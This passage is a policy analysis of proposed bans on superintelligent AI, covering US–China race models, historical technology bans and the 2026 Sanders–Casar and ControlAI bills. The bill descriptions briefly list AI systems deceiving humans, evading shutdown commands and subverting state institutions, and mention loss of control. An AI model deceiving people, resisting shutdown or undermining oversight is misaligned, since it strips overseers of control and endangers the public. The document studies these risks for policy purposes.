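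They might fall much more slowly if rivals depend on copying. Leahy and Alfour, who write for ControlAI, list several ways American companies help their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers "distil" American models, training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, and get systems nearly as good. American laboratories publish important techniques, and some of their employees leave for Chinese companies. Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on China that the country may also want to steal the weights of American models (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the methods for training them, or the chips they run on. Even the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, a partisan article fiercely hostile to Sanders, claims that Chinese developers often closed the gap by "highly suspicious means".

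This is a problem for opponents of a ban. If followers advance mainly by copying the leader, they will have less new work to copy once the leader stops, and *q* may be well below one half. But a laboratory that has nearly caught up by copying may have learned enough to continue by itself, and nobody can take back what the leaders have already published.

The argument also assumes that rivals want to build the banned systems. Lohn thinks China has a different goal from American companies, which he says want the most capable system regardless of cost and hope it will replace much of the workforce and improve itself. Brookings also describes a different Chinese approach, though it notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about reaching general AI. Johnson, by contrast, thinks Beijing now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it together with the spread of everyday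 AI in one state-directed project. An American pause might remove China's reason to hurry if Lohn is right, or give China an opportunity if Johnson is. Speeches and policy documents can't settle how China would respond, because they date from a time when there was no American pause.

### How racing erodes care

The argument that a ban leaves the field to less careful developers assumes that carelessness is a fixed trait of a developer, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats it as a result of competition.

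"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

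Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. In that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n* on average.
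4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also reduces risk, because cutting corners can then help a team less than skill can.

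More surprisingly, the teams are most dangerous when they know how capable they are. With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader who knows a rival is close cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. If two governments showed each other their progress to build trust, they could therefore make a continuing race more dangerous, though the same openness might help them agree to end it. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this conflict and warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

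The model almost reverses Kurzweil's conclusion. If a ban removes one of two teams, the other has nobody to beat, so it has no reason to accept any risk and chooses complete safety. A real lone developer might still be ignorant, overconfident or in a hurry to please its investors, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough precautions remove all danger. But opponents of a ban need to explain why a rival's failure rate would stay the same after the race ended. In the worked example, a fall in that rate from 30% to 20% raised the break-even point from 0.53 to 0.80.

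### When a pause suits both sides

In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues let two states agree to stop, an option Armstrong's teams don't have. They ask whether a moratorium could serve each state's own interest. Critics usually say it could not, because America is better off racing whatever China does, and China can reason the same way about America.

In the new model, by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be much worse than defeat, so *C* can be larger than 1. The two states'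 capabilities also affect who wins, and a quantity called σ makes the result less predictable.

If two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once *C* exceeds about 1.6. A state will pause while its rival races only if *C* exceeds about 8.9.

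The authors distinguish four "worlds" according to which choices are stable. The table gives the values of *C* for each, for equal rivals and for a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice:

| World | Equal rivals | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust: each pauses only if it expects the other to pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
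| Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. With *W* = 0.7, the boundaries for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the outcome also makes pausing easier, and σ = 0.2 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2.

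The results refute the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. They also show that much of the disagreement is over the value of *C*. Someone who thinks the dire risks are speculative will give *C* a low value and arrive at Preemption, while someone who fears extinction will give it a high value and arrive at Trust or Safe Harmony, even if the two agree about China.

The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, at no risk. That is closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to a ban. It also assumes away the problem of control, which is the main reason for wanting a ban. Suppose instead that nobody builds the machine if both states pause, that each values this outcome at 0.5, and that a state which races alone always wins. A state then gains by breaking the pause unless *C* exceeds about 2.3.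 A ban can still be in both states' interests, but they have to fear catastrophe more than in the original model.

Whether governments fear it that much is uncertain. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is growing. They cite the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter, President Biden's executive order of that year, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the government institutes for AI safety that followed. These steps were minor compared with giving up a lead in AI, and American policy has since moved the other way. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

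They also treat each country as a single player that moves once and knows how bad failure would be. The United States elects a president every four years, and a president may care more about the next election than about a distant catastrophe. More countries could also join the race, and the authors expect this would make a pause harder to sustain.

### Restraint, agreement and precursors

Supporters of a ban sometimes reply that restraint by the leading state makes agreement possible. This is plausible in the Trust world, where each state would pause if it believed the other would, because visible restraint by one gives the other a reason to believe it will pause. In the Subversion world, the state that is behind would treat the same restraint as a chance to get ahead.

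There are some hints of willingness in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter and a statement on extinction risk, and warned in 2024 that superintelligence might be far beyond human intelligence. But MIRI wants an international agreement and was looking for encouraging signs, and a scientist's signature doesn't commit the government. On the American side, Beall thought that "maybe there could be a deal" on superintelligence if each country could check that the other was keeping it.

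The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* shows that the sponsors want such a deal too. Their bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the objection about China is strongest against the bill's pause on advanced AI development at home, which would apply whether or not China had agreed to anything.

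ControlAI accepts much of that objection. Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its precursors, the resources, tools and techniques critical to building it. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a machine that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. But they oppose unilateral bans on precursors, and call a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". Armies, scientists and programmers already depend on precursors, and a country that gave them up alone would become poorer and weaker.

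Leahy and Alfour also doubt that such a ban would work. Companies could put the money into better algorithms, run them in the data centres they already have, or move the work abroad. They would rather have countries restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first and hope the others follow. The agreements would include mutual inspection, and sanctions or export controls for those who break the rules.

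This position answers ITIF fairly well. A country that bans only superintelligence keeps its data centres, current models and cyberdefences, and gives up a machine that would be useless if it couldn't be controlled. Raus's complaint that a ban would stop all improvement in AI applies to limits on precursors, and ControlAI doesn't want those to be unilateral either.

A law that bans only the finished machine lets companies come as close to it as they like, which is why MIRI wants to limit research. ControlAI's policy lets companies keep improving the precursors until an agreement takes effect, and the agreement would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined. Such a deal could help two states that would each pause if the other did, since neither would have to go first, but states that still prefer to race would have no reason to sign.

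## What earlier bans on technologies achieved

A ban can leave a technology to less careful developers if rivals keep working when the leaders stop. Nobody has tried banning superintelligence, but scientists and governments have halted or restricted work on several other technologies, and some of those restrictions are old enough to judge. These cases offer evidence on whether people obeyed and whether the forbidden work moved to people who took fewer precautions.

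### Rules that cost little to obey

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at MIT, and that July they published an open letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off the riskier experiments until an international conference could assess them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

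The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. Researchers could resume most experiments if they took precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as using sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which pay for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

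*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, though it admits that more recent events seem to suggest the opposite. Conditions in 1974 were unusually good for self-regulation. Katja Grace notes in a case study for MIRI that the recombinant DNA technique was only a few years old. Few laboratories could use it, they published what they did, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. A scientist who cheated would have gained a few months' lead in experiments that colleagues would have condemned on publication.

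The 14-day rule for human embryos was even easier to obey. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning laboratories from growing human embryos for more than 14 days. Parliament made this limit law in 1990 and set up an authority to license and inspect the laboratories. Most countries still regulate such research strictly and usually allow it only up to 14 days, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026).

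In January 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed the rule as a model for superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who was asking for an international moratorium, repeated Baroness Harding's point that scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days when Warnock proposed the limit (Hansard, 2026). Warnock had therefore dealt with the moral question before the technology existed. Harding thought the resulting framework had given British embryology a competitive advantage.

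The two-day figure also explains why the rule held so well. For about thirty years it forbade something nobody could do. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit, and scientists soon began asking for a longer one. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden work, and the British regulator has since proposed a 28-day limit. The ban on superintelligence that Lord Hunt wants would also come before the technology. But companies are already investing heavily to build superintelligence, whereas no one was investing like that in 1984 to grow embryos for 15 days.

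### Where stem cell research went

The best measurements of whether restrictions drive work abroad come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, which required destroying embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed, and the limit lasted until March 2009. It was much weaker than a ban because scientists could still legally study newer lines with private or state money. Enforcing it mostly meant tracking how federal money was spent.

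Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American scientists would have published without the policy. They counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that Americans had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. American stem cell research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities then found other funding, and others worked with foreign partners.

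The timing casts a little doubt on this estimate. In one version, American output fell by 51% in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August of that year and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. If they are right, the expectation of a restriction caused much of the decline.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share with its share of two unrestricted fields:

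| Authors' location | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Ten countries with tight restrictions | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Both studies found an early dip and then a recovery, so they disagree less than it seems. The definition of the field also matters. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, report that American performance looks worse when the field is defined by papers citing the founding discovery than by papers that use the cells.

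Moon and Cho also looked separately at the creation of new cell lines from embryos, the work Bush had targeted. The American share of it fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while China and Britain each gained about 17 percentage points and South Korea about eight. The American percentages fit counts of roughly two in eight and five in 36, so a handful of papers could change them a lot. Still, the shift is in the direction opponents of bans would predict.

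The table shows that stricter laws had a larger effect. Most of the ten restrictive countries, which included Germany, Italy and Japan, made some or all of this research illegal, and their share of the papers was well under half what their record in the other fields would suggest. But because shares always add up to 100%, this drop would have raised the flexible countries' share even if they had done nothing new and the world's total had shrunk. Interviews are better evidence that some work moved. Vakili and colleagues cite a thesis in which people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance was a reason to enter the field.

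Most scientists seem to have stayed where they were. Oliver Brüstle, a leading German researcher, said in *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) that he thought about leaving every day. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* describes a survey in which American stem cell researchers had received more job offers than colleagues in less contentious fields, but too few of the offers came from abroad to support a firm conclusion. Many didn't need to emigrate because American states funded the research, providing $250 million in 2007. California alone eventually produced 30% of American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with flexible policies.

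Britain and Israel produced more embryonic stem cell research than their record in related fields would predict, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Britain licensed every project that used embryos, so some of the research went to a country with closer supervision than a privately funded American laboratory had. Research in South Korea was less careful. Hwang Woo-suk announced there that he had made cell lines matched to individual patients, which alarmed American scientists, who feared they were falling behind. His results turned out to be fraudulent, so relaxing the American rules to catch up with him would have been a response to a lead that did not exist.

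### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest failure. In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles soon afterwards. Britain proposed a treaty committing every country to do the same. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before the signing.

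That programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents, and its factories could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Its safety record was poor. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Western governments got their best evidence in October 1989, seventeen years after the signing, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Leitenberg uses Politburo documents to show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996, and the three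 main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote.

The Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the American withdrawal, and the withdrawal didn't weaken it. This is evidence against the hope that rivals who copy the leader will slow down once the leader stops. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, partly because the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details. When there were no new American weapons to copy, Soviet scientists carried on with the new methods of molecular genetics.

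Until mid-1971, American intelligence used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its work. A Soviet official who believed this might have thought his country was only keeping up. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to cheat. If he is wrong, the case against unilateral restraint is weaker and the case for inspection is stronger, because inspectors could have shown Moscow that the American programme was over.

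Inspectors would have had a difficult job. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that ordinary pharmaceutical and biotechnology facilities have equipment and expertise that a weapons programme could use. The treaty did at least make such weapons disreputable. No state today admits to having or wanting them, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, but a government may still build them and lie about it.

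### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban took effect in 1998. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not building them, and it doesn't provide for inspections. China was advertising a portable model at the time, and the United States had been developing its own. The ban has still held fairly well, and no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

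Armies gave up little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the ban allows rangefinders, devices that dazzle people temporarily, and lasers that blind someone by accident.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition active since 2013, wants similar limits on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that produced the laser ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The campaign has still not won a comprehensive treaty. The Geneva talks require consensus, so a single military power can block a text that nearly every other country supports.

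Armies would have to give up more under this ban. A drone that finds its own target can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, so autonomy is valuable in the wars that armies now expect to fight. Governments also disagree about how much human control is enough, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software requires permission to fire.

### Gene-edited babies

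Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. Seventy countries ban it, Hunt reports, and scientists have long agreed that it is too dangerous. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, to try to protect them from HIV.

He Jiankui and his collaborators forged ethical review papers to get past the rules, according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* (2019). Moritsugu's *Chinese scientist linked to gene-edited babies sentenced to prison* (2019) reports that the court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime only afterwards. DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019) quotes the court's finding that He and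 two assistants had acted "in seeking fame and wealth".

The breach was easy to detect because He Jiankui wanted fame and publicised the births himself in a YouTube video. No inspector had stopped him. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have good reason to keep quiet, so although his is the only known case, there may be others.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, is exploring whether to do its embryo-editing research elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, a reporter told KQED. The company has raised $30 million, and its investors include OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to The Independent. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes two other start-ups with similar ambitions. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which tests its gene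 editors in New York on stem cells taken from donated embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie said it may be time to reconsider the ban on making babies from edited embryos.

Tie's case depends on better technology. The tool He Jiankui used cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause large unintended changes, whereas newer "base editors" change a single letter. Amander Clark, a biologist quoted by Hunt, dismissed embryo editing six years ago but now thinks it could become possible. A ban based on danger should be lifted if the danger goes away. But investors will want it lifted sooner than cautious scientists will, and they may need only one country to allow embryo editing.

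### The cases compared

Four features seem to affect whether a ban holds: how easily lawmakers can define the forbidden thing, how easily others can detect it, how many people or organisations are capable of it, and how much someone would gain by breaking the ban. The ratings below are rough judgements. The last two rows concern bans that no country has enacted.

| Case | Definition | Detection | Capable actors | Reward for cheating | Outcome |
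|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Easy | Fairly easy, because scientists published | Few | Low | Held for seven months |
| US stem cell funding limit, 2001–09 | Easy | Easy, through grant accounts | Many | Low, because other money was legal | Held, but work continued with other money and partners |
| Biological weapons | Hard, because it depends on purpose | Hard | Few at first, more now | High for a suspicious state | Soviet Union and Iraq broke it |
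| Blinding lasers | Fairly easy | Hard before use, easier afterwards | Many armies | Low | Mostly held |
| Germline editing | Easy | Hard unless someone talks | Many laboratories | Moderate and rising | One known offender |
| 14-day embryo rule | Very easy | Fairly easy in licensed laboratories | Few | Low until recently | Held |
| Autonomous weapons | Hard | Hard | Many | High | No comprehensive treaty |
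| Androids | Fairly easy | Easy in public, harder in homes | Many | Low to moderate | No ban |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Possible now, harder as costs fall | Few | Extremely high | No ban |

The reward for cheating best matches which bans held and which failed. The recombinant DNA moratorium had no inspectors and the blinding laser ban has none, but both held because cheats stood to gain little. Bans also seem to work better when the banned technology is easy to define, although that did not stop He Jiankui. The number of actors able to develop the technology matches the outcomes worst, since a few Soviet officials and scientists were enough to ruin the biological weapons treaty.

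Seven cases are too few to show much about four features, particularly when the features tend to occur together. People also remember bans that succeeded or failed dramatically, and may forget one that quietly ended a line of work. Politicians choose their examples from the bans people remember. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lord Markham, who opposed a one-sided moratorium, cited North Korea's nuclear weapons. Lord Clement-Jones claimed that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, but the last countries did not join until 2009.

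### Androids on the same scale

A lawmaker could define androids reasonably well by listing features such as lifelike skin and a human face, though like any rule about appearance, the definition would have borderline cases. Anyone who met an android in a shop or hospital could report it, but one kept at home would be harder to find.

A ban on androids would affect many companies, because many could make a lifelike shell for a robot. Most would lose little, since a robot that looks like a machine can carry boxes or clean floors just as well. The main exceptions are in companionship and entertainment, where customers may be paying mostly for the human appearance. The ban would therefore probably work about as well as the one on lasers, with a small illegal trade.

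A ban might lead manufacturers to move abroad, but this would matter less than it does for weapons. If the worry is that androids deceive people or blur the line between humans and machines, an android in another country mostly affects people there. The argument that a ban leaves the work to less careful developers is therefore weak for these harms.

### Frontier AI on the same scale

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, shares some features with the technologies that were easiest to ban and some with those that were hardest. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train such systems, which makes an agreement easier to imagine. But there is no test for superintelligence, so a law would have to rely on substitute criteria, as lawyers do when they cannot define a weapon by its purpose.

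Secret training of a superintelligence is easier to detect than critics in the Lords supposed, because for now it requires large data centres. Monitoring chips would make it even harder to hide. Markham argued that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide, even for a group like al-Qaeda, and he may prove right later if the computation needed keeps falling. Inspectors would also face a version of the Soviet problem, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers and run forbidden research.

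The reward for cheating on a ban would be larger for frontier AI than in any of these cases. Preventive's $30 million is a large sum in embryo editing, but four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 20,000 times as much. No ban in the table had to restrain an industry of that size. Governments may also expect military advantages, as the Soviet leadership did. The reward would be much smaller if anyone tempted to cheat became convinced that they could not control the AI they built.

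The Future of Life Institute's letter of 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months, is roughly comparable to Berg's letter of 1974, which led to a pause of seven. In both cases, a pause needed only a small number of laboratories to cooperate. The biologists all stopped, while the leading AI developers carried on. Berg's signatories included scientists who would have done the experiments themselves, and they risked little more than a delay to their papers. Most signatories of the 2023 letter did not run the laboratories they were asking to stop, and the companies that did expected their rivals to overtake them during the six months.

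## What the bills and draft treaty of 2025 and 2026 would forbid

Nobody has devised a test for superintelligence, so a ban on it must either describe the machine in words or restrict something easier to measure. Three recent texts do some of both: a bill for the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a bill by the campaign group ControlAI that a Labour MP took to the House of Commons, and an international agreement drafted by researchers at MIRI for a coalition led by the United States and China. None is in force, and none treats a humanlike body as a reason to restrict a machine.

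### The American bill

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from September 3, 2026, used a very wide definition of superintelligence. By September 23, when Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate, their description had become narrower. The sponsors' announcement from that day, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, differs from the summary in several ways:

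| | Summary, September 3 | Announcement, September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human ability | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range of abilities | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

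The most important change is the removal of the word "match". A program that did bookkeeping, translation, programming and legal research as well as a competent professional, but no better, would be a superintelligence under the summary's wording but not under the later wording, because it would match people across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them at any. Developers would probably build such a program before one that outdid people at most tasks, so the earlier wording would have stopped them sooner. It might also have outlawed products already on sale, because neither version specifies whether the human in the comparison is an average person or an expert.

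News reports about the introduced bill match the narrower version. The Standard describes a ban on AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". These are paraphrases, so the bill itself may still contain a phrase such as "easily be modified". The sponsors may not have thought the difference important, since a September 3 press release from Sanders's office already used "surpass" where that day's summary said "match or exceed".

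The bill would forbid people to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding it. The ban would be permanent, but Sanders later asked in his October article only for a ban until a federal body guaranteed safety.

A separate ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", even if they aren't superintelligent. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01 also mentions evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This part of the bill would probably affect companies first. "Deceive humans" is especially broad, because almost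 any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Unless the bill or a regulator limits the term to systems that deceive people without being asked, it could cover most language models.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Because the definition covers both kinds of operation, a developer could not avoid the limit by changing the number format. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that its developer had not yet released. The Standard reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who left posts vacant, or a Congress that refused to fund them, could therefore prolong the pause without a vote.

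The department would be a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. Once it was running, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The department could order a company to alter a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a forced dissolution that cancels the company's charter.

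The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to deal with other countries. The new department would work with the State Department to seek agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause on those terms.

### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence differently, by what a system could do to the state, and doesn't mention intelligence. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

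This avoids comparing a machine with people in hundreds of fields and focuses on the danger that worries supporters of a ban. It also doesn't depend on the machine's goals. A perfectly obedient system would qualify if it could defeat the army, which suits people who fear the system's owners as much as the system itself.

The definition doesn't quite describe superintelligence. It might cover a narrow hacking program that could cripple police communications across the country, even if the program could do nothing else, and it might exclude a system that far outdid every human mathematician, at least until someone showed that the system could also outwit the authorities. To prove in court that a machine could defeat the armed forces before it had tried, prosecutors would have to rely on tests of much smaller abilities.

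ControlAI's answer is to restrict precursors, which the draft divides into resources, skills and "accelerants":

| Precursor | What the draft covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips and systems built mainly to speed up AI work | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what known purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction | Require precautions against improving these skills, and punish deliberate improvement |
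| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Make it a crime to pursue |

The draft sets no numerical threshold for computing power. Ministers would monitor where computing power goes, and the criminal law would apply to how developers use it.

The offences are broad. Deliberately trying to materially improve one of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and so does automating research. A developer can also commit the offence by recklessly disregarding the risk, and a court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a listed skill. Neither an intended benefit nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Suppose a British company trains an agent to break into its clients' networks on its own so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The purpose is useful and the clients have authorised the break-ins, but the company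 could still be developing a forbidden skill, because the agent could break into other networks just as well without their owners' permission.

Individuals could receive up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with daily fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover if it carried on. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally destroy them.

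The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could give some of the work to another public authority. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results, which would stop a developer from training its system to pass the next inspection. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if one of the four skills posed, or was getting close to posing, a material risk to national security. This power would apply even if the company had broken no law.

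The draft makes it an offence to ignore the required precautions in section 13(9), but the penalty clause refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing the rules. Parliament could easily correct this. A harder problem is that ControlAI's writers Leahy and Alfour oppose unilateral bans on precursors, yet the draft would forbid British developers to automate AI research, or to improve four kinds of skill, before any other country had agreed to the same bans. Only the draft's treatment of compute, which it would monitor but not ban, clearly fits their argument.

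The law would apply when a substantial part of a project's technical, computational, operational or organisational steps took place in the United Kingdom. A London laboratory probably couldn't avoid it just by renting a data centre in Texas, but the law wouldn't cover a project carried out wholly in California. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide agreement and arrange a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. According to the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and intends it as a first step towards such an agreement.

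Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a version of ControlAI's draft to the Commons in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes a definition from Sobel's version that matches ControlAI's, except that "capability" is singular. The article also describes limits on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a treaty, all of which appear in the draft. Sobel's version may differ from the draft in details such as the maximum sentence.

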